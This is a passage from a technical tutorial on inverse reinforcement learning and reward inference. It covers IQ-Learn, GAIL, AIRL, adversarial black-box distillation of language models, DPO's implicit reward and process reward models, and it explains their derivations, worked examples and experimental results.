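Garg and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to add the method to existing soft Q-learning programs. In 2021 it scored three to seven times higher than earlier imitation methods on Atari games, with a third as many steps in the environment. It also beat earlier methods when it had only one expert demonstration and no access to the environment. The rewards it recovered correlated strongly with the true ones in the training environment, but this does not guarantee correct predictions under different dynamics.

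In a random environment, the formula needs the average of V(s′) inside φ. Using a single observed next state instead biases the result, as it does in path consistency learning. Rawat and Rust describe GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Enoch Kang and colleagues that trains a second neural network to predict this average. Kang and colleagues also show that IQ-Learn does not determine Q-values for states and actions outside the expert's data. To make the reward unique, GLADIUS assumes that the reward for one action in each state is known. It comes with a proof that training converges to the global optimum, provided that the networks can represent the true functions.

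van der Laan and colleagues add confidence intervals. They estimate the policy and the transitions with flexible machine-learning methods, and then correct for the errors these estimates introduce into quantities such as the value of a new policy.

### When the expert is not softmax-rational

All these methods assume that the expert follows a softmax policy over correct soft Q-values. An expert that always takes the best action breaks this assumption. Its choices show which action is best in each state, but not by how much. A constant reward also fits these choices, since it makes every action optimal.

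Errors in the expert's planning are harder to notice because they can look like preferences. Suppose the engine owner has the usual rewards and λ = 1 but ignores the future. The owner then keeps a worn engine with probability 0.668 and a good one with probability 0.818. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows the reward for replacement would mistake this shortsightedness for a tolerance for worn engines, inferring rewards of 0.74 for keeping a worn engine and 1.27 for keeping a good one, instead of 0.2 and 1.

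False beliefs have a similar effect. Rawat and Rust discuss a study of professional tennis players whose choices of serve were not optimal. The reward is known because a server wants to win the game, so the researchers could estimate the players' beliefs, and they attributed the poor choices to those beliefs. If both the reward and the beliefs are unknown, researchers generally cannot separate them using choices alone. Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly.

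The log-policy reward fits any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a good fit to past choices is not evidence that the expert is softmax-rational. We can test that assumption only if we restrict the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if no reward in the chosen class fits the expert, their method approaches the policy, among those the class can produce, whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from the expert's. This guarantee is about imitation, and the reward behind that policy may still be wrong.

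A stronger test is to predict behavior under conditions that were not in the data. In a study that Rawat and Rust cite, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group's behavior would change.

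## The reward as a discriminator's score

On-policy distillation rewards each action with the expert's log-probability minus the learner's, so it needs an expert whose probabilities we can compute. A human driver or a proprietary language model gives us only samples of its behavior. We can still estimate the difference in log-probabilities from samples by training a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's.

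### A classifier that estimates a log-ratio

Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of examples from the expert and the learner. For each example x it outputs D(x), the probability that x came from the expert. Training maximizes the average log-probability of the correct label, which is proportional to

E_expert[log D(x)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(x))].

Let p(x) be the expert's density and q(x) the learner's. Each x contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the total, and a flexible enough discriminator can choose D separately for every x. The derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero when

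D = p/(p + q).

This is the maximum because both logarithms are concave. Since 1 − D = q/(p + q), the denominators cancel when we subtract the logarithms:

log D − log(1 − D) = log p − log q.

The left side is the log-odds, a number that most classifiers compute anyway before converting it to a probability.

Suppose the expert replaces a worn engine with probability 0.6 and the learner does so with probability 0.2. The best discriminator gives D = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for replacing and 0.4/1.2 = 0.33 for keeping, so the log-odds are 1.10 and −0.69. With twice as many learner examples as expert examples, both log-odds would be lower by 0.69, so the mix of examples adds an arbitrary constant to the score.

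### Following a score that keeps changing

The learner's average score in this example is 0.2 × 1.099 − 0.8 × 0.693 = −0.335. In general, the average of log p − log q over the learner's behavior is −KL(q‖p), where q is the learner's distribution and p is the expert's.

A learning algorithm treats the score as a fixed reward while it changes the policy, although the score depends on q. Ignoring this dependence makes no difference for small changes, because the change in log q alters the expected score only by the sum of the changes in probability, which is zero. A small step that raises the expected score therefore lowers the KL divergence, and we can then retrain the discriminator for the new policy.

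A large step can overshoot. A learner that maximized the fixed scores of 1.10 and −0.69 would always replace the engine. A mirror-descent update with step size 1 instead multiplies each probability by the exponential of its score, which gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a perfect discriminator and a single decision, the learner matches the expert after one update.

In a sequence of decisions, x is a state together with an action, and p and q are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the learner produce that pair. The log-ratio then has two parts,

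log[π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)] + log[d_E(s)/d(s)],

where d_E(s) and d(s) are the frequencies with which each of them visits the state. The first part is the reward used in distillation. The second rewards the learner for reaching states that the expert visits more often than the learner does, so it encourages the learner to recover from its mistakes. The score minimizes the KL divergence between these frequencies, which is generally different from the divergence between whole trajectories.

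### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the idea of training a model against a discriminator. A generator learns to produce samples, such as images, that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real data. The paper proves that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator can change its distribution freely in small steps. Neural networks only approximate these conditions.

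Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the method to behavior. Their algorithm, usually called GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly to separate these records from the expert's.
3. Use the discriminator's output as a reward, and improve the policy with one step of TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move.

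Ho and Ermon derived this algorithm from inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that if we infer a reward from the expert and then train a policy on it, the policy minimizes a distance between its state–action frequencies and the expert's, minus an entropy bonus. The distance is the conjugate of the penalty we place on the inferred reward. With no penalty, the policy must match the expert's frequencies exactly. This is a bad goal when we have only a few recordings, because it forbids every action that doesn't appear in them. GAIL's penalty makes the distance equal to the discriminator's best score on the classification problem.

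GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), not the log-odds. (In the paper's notation, D is the probability that the example came from the learner, so D and 1 − D are swapped in its formulas.) Training on this reward minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences from p and from q to their average. This sum is at most 1.39 nats, whereas the KL divergence between p and q can be infinite.

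Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however many recordings it was given. It matched the expert at controlling a humanoid body, where behavioral cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, moving a simulated arm to a target.

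The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage because the recordings kept only a fraction of each trajectory's steps. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the full trajectories are available. They also report that GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps but may take 25 million steps in the environment. Their own method reuses old experience and needs about a tenth as many environment steps on average.

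### Three rewards from one discriminator

Researchers have used at least three rewards based on D:

| Reward | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.75 | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | Both |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.39 | Positive only |
| log D | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.29 | Negative only |

The first reward is the sum of the other two. All three increase with D, so they rank single actions the same way. But their levels differ, which matters when the agent's actions determine how long an episode lasts.

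Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere. With a reward of −log(1 − D), a 10-step episode has an undiscounted return of 6.9 and a 100-step episode has 69, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going. With a reward of log D, the returns are −6.9 and −69, so it gains by ending the episode early. With the log-odds as the reward, both returns are zero.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the first bias in a small example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal and D = 0 for the move back. With natural logarithms, GAIL's rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the detour. The discriminator classifies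 the backward move correctly, but the lowest reward it can give is zero, so the learner loses nothing by moving back and then earns the reward for the first move a second time.

The log-odds would heavily penalize the backward move. But early in training, the discriminator can easily tell most of the learner's behavior from the expert's. If D is 0.1, the reward is −2.20 per step, and the agent may learn to end the episode to avoid further penalties.

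These biases can make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so GAIL's reward was a constant 0.69 per step and gave the agent no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioral cloning. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that the agent has learned from the demonstrations.

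The bias arises because the usual set-up gives zero reward by default for all time after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of an episode and never leaves, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. Every episode then lasts forever, so adding a constant to the reward no longer favors long or short episodes. On two robot-arm tasks where the goal was to finish quickly, GAIL's reward failed completely without this change, even with 600 demonstrations. With the change, the agent soon learned from human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality.

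### Why the score goes flat

The log-odds reward is zero everywhere once imitation has succeeded. This suits imitation, because the reward no longer favors any change to the policy. But we cannot use the final discriminator to train a new agent, since it gives every action the same score. In the engine example, the log-odds of replacing fall from 1.10 to 0 as the learner improves, even though the expert's preference for replacing has not changed.

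Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, keep the information by separating the two densities. We usually know the learner's probabilities, so the discriminator does not have to learn them. It only has to learn the expert's density, which they write in the maximum-entropy form exp(R(τ))/Z for a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ). The discriminator becomes

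D(τ) = [exp(R(τ))/Z] / [exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

The discriminator D has log-odds R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), where q is the learner's distribution over trajectories. When the learner maximizes the average log-odds over its own trajectories, it maximizes expected reward plus entropy, apart from the constant log Z. The best discriminator has exp(R(τ))/Z = p(τ), where p is the demonstrator's distribution, which does not depend on the learner. The learned reward therefore stays the same when q matches p and D becomes 0.5.

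Finn and colleagues prove that this training procedure is a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The best value of Z for the discriminator is an importance-sampling estimate of the true sum over trajectories, an average over sampled trajectories weighted to correct for how often each appears in the sample. With that value, the discriminator's loss has the same gradient with respect to the reward as the loss in inverse reinforcement learning. The paper contains no experiments. In their 2026 tutorial, Dai and Du likewise treat adversarial networks and inverse reinforcement learning as energy-based models that differ mostly in how they handle normalization and sampling.

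### From trajectories to single actions

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried the trajectory version and found that it worked only on the simplest of four tasks, balancing a pendulum. A discriminator that sees whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a noisy signal. Their own method, AIRL, uses single steps:

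D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / [exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)].

The policy's reward is the log-odds, f(s,a) − log π(a|s). When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's output D is 0.5, so exp(f) must equal π and f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). The log-odds are then zero, but f keeps these values. Before then, f also contains the log-ratio of how often the expert and the learner visit the state, so it depends more on the learner than it does in the trajectory version.

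What remains is the log-policy reward (the expert's soft advantage), under which a new agent keeps the expert's action probabilities even if the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term built from a second learned function h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The hope is that h absorbs the soft value and leaves the true reward in g. Provably, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value plus a constant, if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state. The environment must be deterministic, because otherwise f is only a noisy estimate of the advantage based on one next state. And every two states must be linked, either directly, meaning that some state can lead to either of them in one step, or through a chain of such links.

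A board game with alternating turns fails the last condition. Every move passes the turn to the other player, so no position can lead in one move to both White's turn and Black's turn. The method could then add one constant to the reward of every position where it is White's turn, and a different constant to the rest, without changing the fit.

### The transfer experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues learned rewards in one environment and then used them to train new policies in another. In randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, a reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward up to a constant, and the policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. A reward that could also depend on the action produced a policy only slightly better than random choice.

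In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently led the agent to the goal. The other learned rewards favored the old route, which was now blocked. The hardest test used a four-legged simulated "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it had to find a new way to move:

| Source of the policy for the disabled ant | Score |
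|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the trajectory method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred without further training | −58.8 |

AIRL's ant turned to face forward and crawled with its two working legs, while the other methods' ants failed to move forward. The AIRL ant still scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward.

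When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL imitated the expert about equally well, but AIRL did worse if its reward could depend only on the state. On Half-Cheetah, a running task where the expert scored 1,811, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

### Learning from a language model's text alone

Companies that sell access to a language model often provide its responses but not its token probabilities. The usual way to learn from such a model is to clone its responses, which *SODA* (2026) calls the de facto baseline. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called GAD that uses a discriminator instead. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the discriminator was a copy of the student with an extra output for a score.

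GAD's discriminator compares two responses to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student. The difference between their scores is the log-odds that the first response is the teacher's. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that this comparison recovers the same log-ratio. Let the teacher and the student produce response A with probabilities τ(A) and q(A), and likewise for B. The teacher writes A and the student B with probability τ(A)q(B), and the reverse happens with probability τ(B)q(A). The best score difference is the log of the ratio of these two products, so each response's score must be

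log[τ(y)/q(y)] + a constant for the prompt.

If the teacher writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the student does the reverse, the discriminator scores A above B by log 16 = 2.77. The student learns with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and so removes any constant shared by all the scores. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. As the student approaches the teacher, the true differences in score shrink, and this division magnifies the discriminator's errors.

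Unlike ordinary on-policy distillation, GAD gives only one number for a whole response. It still did better than cloning. In the table, GPT-4o graded the responses to a set of real user prompts, and 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own answers:

| Student | Before training | Cloning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
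| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The teacher scored 51.7, so the largest student slightly exceeded it by this measure. But that student's responses averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 after cloning. GPT-4o's instructions listed "level of detail" among the qualities to grade, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. In a separate test, human graders preferred GAD's responses more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

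Ma and colleagues later trained GAD again and used three other language models as graders. The choice of grader mattered about as much as the method. Averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD's advantage over cloning for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student was 0.1, 0.5 or 1.9 points, depending on the grader, compared with about 1.7 in the original experiments. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the advantage was 1.1 to 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 originally.

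### How the discriminator fails

A discriminator's score is reliable only for the kind of behavior it was trained on. Ye and colleagues tested this by freezing the discriminator and training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to write responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

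The two models also have to be evenly matched, because if the discriminator can always identify the student's responses, its scores give little guidance about which of them are better. GAD starts with a warm-up, where the student clones the teacher's responses and the discriminator learns to recognize them. For the 7-billion-parameter student, omitting the student's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, and omitting the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below cloning. Training the 3-billion-parameter student against a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

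Continual retraining can also make the discriminator lose its ability to recognize mistakes that the student has stopped making but could make again. Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator training batch with comparisons from about the last 16 steps, while the student still learns only from its new responses. Their method raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD and scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, grader and prompt set. In one run, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance fell from six to one.

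With this mixture, the score is no longer the log-ratio of teacher to current student. In the example above, suppose that recent students chose A half the time. The denominator is then 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and the difference in score falls from 2.77 to 2.01. The reward can also still favor A after the student matches the teacher. If the student reaches 80% while the older responses are still at 50%, A scores 0.77 above B, so the student goes on to choose A more often than the teacher does, until the older responses drop out of the pool. Ma and colleagues accept some bias of this kind in return for less noise. Kostrikov and colleagues made a similar compromise when they trained their discriminator on stored experience from earlier policies.

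### Recognizing good reasoning or only its style

Many tasks have demonstrations but no program that can check the answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to reason from pairs of questions and expert answers, such as highly rated answers on a question-and-answer website. The model learns to write answers like the expert's, while a critic learns to tell the model's answers from the expert's. Both reason before they answer and learn by reinforcement learning.

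The log-ratio reflects every difference between expert and learner, including differences in wording that have nothing to do with quality and are often the easiest to detect. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a critic trained to separate expert reasoning from the model's own tends to learn style instead of quality.

It addresses this by changing the two sets of examples. The positive set contains the expert's reasoning and the model's attempts that reach the expert's answer. The negative set contains the model's other attempts, along with expert reasoning to which the researchers have added errors. The identity for the best discriminator holds for any two sets, so the score now estimates the log-ratio of the positive density to the negative one. Phrasing that is equally common in both sets does not affect the score.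 The labels are still imperfect, because an attempt can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a mostly sound attempt can end in a wrong answer.

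## Language-model log-probabilities as rewards and Q-values

A discriminator learns from examples of good behavior, but people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. Their choices can train a language model, and the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained and original models give a response acts as its reward. Some researchers argue that a language model already contains a reward function after ordinary training on text, without any comparisons.

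### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model fine-tuned on good examples. This model writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to score the chosen responses higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores while staying close to the starting model.

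To turn choices into rewards, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that someone prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

which is a softmax over two rewards with a temperature of 1. The gap between the rewards is the log-odds of the preference, so if 80% of people prefer A to B, the reward of A is higher by log 4 = 1.386. An agent's behavior alone leaves the scale of its rewards open, but here the model fixes the scale by assumption. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that the assumption is unreasonable when the preferences come from many different raters, although they use it for most of their analysis.

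Now treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. The language model should maximize the expected reward minus λKL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting model. This is the single choice with a reference distribution again, so the best policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ)/Z(x).

Z(x) is again a sum over too many responses to compute, but taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

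r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

### Direct preference optimization

The unknown term λ log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to train the language model directly on the preferences. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log σ(λ log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − λ log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]),

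where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts log-odds to a probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. The λ times log-ratio is called the implicit reward.

Suppose the starting model writes response A with probability 0.02 and response B with probability 0.04, and 80% of people prefer A. The difference between the two log-ratios must then be 1.386/λ:

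| Penalty weight λ | Factor by which the odds of A over B rise | Final odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 to 1 |

With a small penalty, a preference that one person in five does not share becomes a near certainty.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by the probability that the model gives to the opposite preference. Suppose 80 out of 100 labels prefer A. Once the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A, the 80 labels for A each have weight 0.2 and the 20 labels for B each have weight 0.8, so their effects cancel. If the data contain only one label for a pair, no opposing label balances it, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-probabilities grows. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without these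 weights could make the language model degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization" also proves that the implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to an added term that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward sets this term so that every prompt has a soft value of zero under the starting model, which means we cannot use it to compare responses to different prompts. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue.

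### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. With λ = 0.5, the model in the example could reach the right odds by lowering A from 0.02 to 0.01 and B from 0.04 to 0.00125. The implicit rewards would then be −0.347 and −1.733, and their difference would still be 1.386.

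Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that we should expect such a fall. The implicit reward, averaged over the starting model's own responses, is −λKL(π₀‖π), which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Researchers often create the starting model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. These then resemble the model's own responses, so their average log-ratio has to fall too. In a summarization experiment, the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses both fell after such fine-tuning, while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the log-ratios of the chosen responses stayed above zero. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which nobody has compared.

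### From whole responses to single tokens

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the environment is deterministic, and the soft Bellman equations give an exact formula for each token:

λ log[π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token and V is the soft value with reference π₀. When we sum over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus V of the prompt. The DPO loss is therefore the same whether we treat the response as one action or as many.

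If the reward comes only at the end, each earlier token's log-ratio measures how much the token changes the soft value. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the starting model gets each of them right half the time. The reward is 2 if both steps are right and 0 otherwise, and λ = 1. At the optimum, the log-ratios are:

| Solution | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
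| Right, wrong | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, right | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, wrong | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The last three solutions earn the same reward and have the same total log-ratio, but in each one the negative log-ratio falls on the step that ruined the solution. This division of credit is unique because the probabilities must sum to one after every prefix. Learning it requires data that cover all the continuations.

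Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The changed words stood out in the token rewards, while the other tokens kept similar rewards. This was a qualitative check on a few examples.

The formula also implies that searching for likely text under a DPO model amounts to searching for text with high reward, including the penalty for departing from π₀. When the search kept the five most likely partial summaries at each step, GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one 10 to 15 percentage points more often. When it kept more than five, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret as over-optimizing an imperfect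 reward.

The same log-ratio can steer another model. Some methods multiply a large model's token probabilities by the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned version. Under the token-level interpretation, this adds the small model's advantages to the large model's log-probabilities.

### Step rewards learned from final answers

For mathematics problems, we often know whether the final answer is right but not which step went wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, the implicit process reward model, that learns from final-answer labels. Let R be λ times the log-ratio of a whole response. The loss is −log σ(R) for a correct response and −log(1 − σ(R)) for an incorrect one. After training, each step's log-ratio serves as its reward.

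Because this loss scores each response alone, the prompt constant no longer cancels. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, no model can increase the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of 1/p. If all correct responses have the same score, that score is therefore at most λ log(1/p). With λ = 0.1 and a problem that the starting model solves 90% of the time, the limit is 0.011, so a correct response would get an estimated 50.3% chance of being correct. A network can exceed this limit on its training examples because they are a tiny fraction of all correct responses.

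Gao and colleagues focus on another problem, which is that the training loss constrains only the total score of a finished response, but we use the scores of its parts. Many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit the same labels, so a network may assign credit to formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

The method scores every prefix by averaging λ times the log-ratio over the tokens written so far, and trains this score to predict whether the response ends correctly. Each prefix's label comes from only one continuation. Without the extra margin the method adds between right and wrong responses, the prediction would approach the probability of success from that prefix over many samples.

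On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in solutions, a model with 600 million parameters had an F1 score of 39.1, compared with 25.4 for the earlier method and 27.8 for a DPO model. F1 balances missed errors against false alarms. Choosing the best of several solutions by the new model's scores gave 28.1% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for the earlier method and 25.1% for the DPO model. Reinforcement learning with the new scores gave an average accuracy of 16.3%, compared with 14.0% with the DPO model's scores.

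The averaging makes the reward of a single token harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues calculate this reward as the difference between the running totals before and after the token. If the average stays at 1 throughout a response, the total grows by 1 with every token, even though no token has changed the predicted chance of success. They therefore describe the difference as a local shaping signal rather than a change in probability.

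Process rewards can also use log-probabilities of correctness. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes CRM, a method that estimates the probability h that each step introduces the first error and rewards the step with log(1 − h). These rewards sum to the log-probability that no step has gone wrong. For three steps with h equal to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the sum is log 0.405 = −0.904, mostly from the last step.

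### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

An ordinary, or explicit, reward model adds one layer to a language model and computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio as its score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

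In their simplest test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In the training data, the four preferred responses expressed agreement and the four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

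Razin and colleagues trace this failure to how the scores change during training. An explicit model's update raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which often means similar meanings. An implicit model's update depends on the particular tokens. Two words that would fit in the same place compete for probability, so raising one can lower the other even if they mean the same thing. They also analyze a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations. In this case, training changes the logits (the network's scores before the softmax) only for tokens in the training data. The gap between the logits of two unseen tokens never changes, so the implicit model's accuracy on them stays at 50%.

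Razin and colleagues then ran more realistic tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked the preferred response higher:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
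| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did worse when the wording changed, but after training on chat they did about 10 percentage points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not settle the reason for this advantage, so the results do not support a general rule that implicit rewards transfer badly.

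A popular alternative explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%, but the implicit model failed to generate a single valid route.

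This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the starting model's. To score correct responses higher than incorrect ones by a margin δ, the model needs to raise their probability by a factor of at most exp(δ/λ). For a margin of 1 and λ = 0.5, the factor is 7.4. If the starting model finds a valid route once in a billion attempts, the trained model can score every valid route above every invalid one and still find a valid route only about seven times in a billion.

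### Why a separate reward model can still help

In theory, a separate reward model should add nothing. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on the preferences give the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of reward functions and training reaches the exact optimum. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the optimal policies. The reward model learns only from the preference data, and sampling more responses from the language model adds no human judgments.

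In their experiments with summaries, the two methods still gave different results. Both methods used the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same human preferences. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a separate reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o preferred summaries from the policy trained online to those from ordinary DPO. Even a policy already trained with DPO improved after a round of online training, with no new human data.

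Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Both versions used the same penalty for leaving the reference, so a difference in regularization cannot explain the whole gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimization easier. The online round still helped when all the preference data came from one policy, so the reward model's advantage did not depend on varied data.

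Explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than models that add up token log-probabilities. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward closed only part of the gap. The more accurate reward models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

Their preferred explanation is that a reward can be simpler than the policy that maximizes it. To judge a path through a maze, we only need to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must specify which way to turn at every junction. If training finds simple functions more easily, it can learn a simple reward from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at selecting summaries as reward models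 of the policy's size.

The Hamiltonian-cycle result limits this explanation but does not refute it. It shows that an implicit reward model can score responses accurately without being able to generate good ones, so the difficulty of generation does not by itself explain inaccurate implicit rewards. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained with RLHF.

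### Are a language model's logits Q-values?

So far the rewards have come from human choices or checked answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward.

Their argument starts from IQ-Learn, which infers a Q-function from an expert's behavior and reduces to behavioral cloning if nothing limits the size of the rewards. Next-token training is also behavioral cloning, with the authors of the training text as the experts. It maximizes the log-probability of each token under a softmax of the logits. The logits are therefore a solution to the IQ-Learn problem, and we can treat them as soft Q-values. Reversing the soft Bellman equation, with a temperature of 1 and no discounting, gives the endogenous reward of a token:

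r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

The mathematics is correct, but the problem has infinitely many solutions, because adding the same number to all the logits after a prefix doesn't change the softmax output. *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from the matching sets of solutions that the logits are identical to the soft Q-function, but the match shows only that they are the soft Q-values of some reward function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues stated this weaker result in 2024 and warned that the reward function might not be well behaved.

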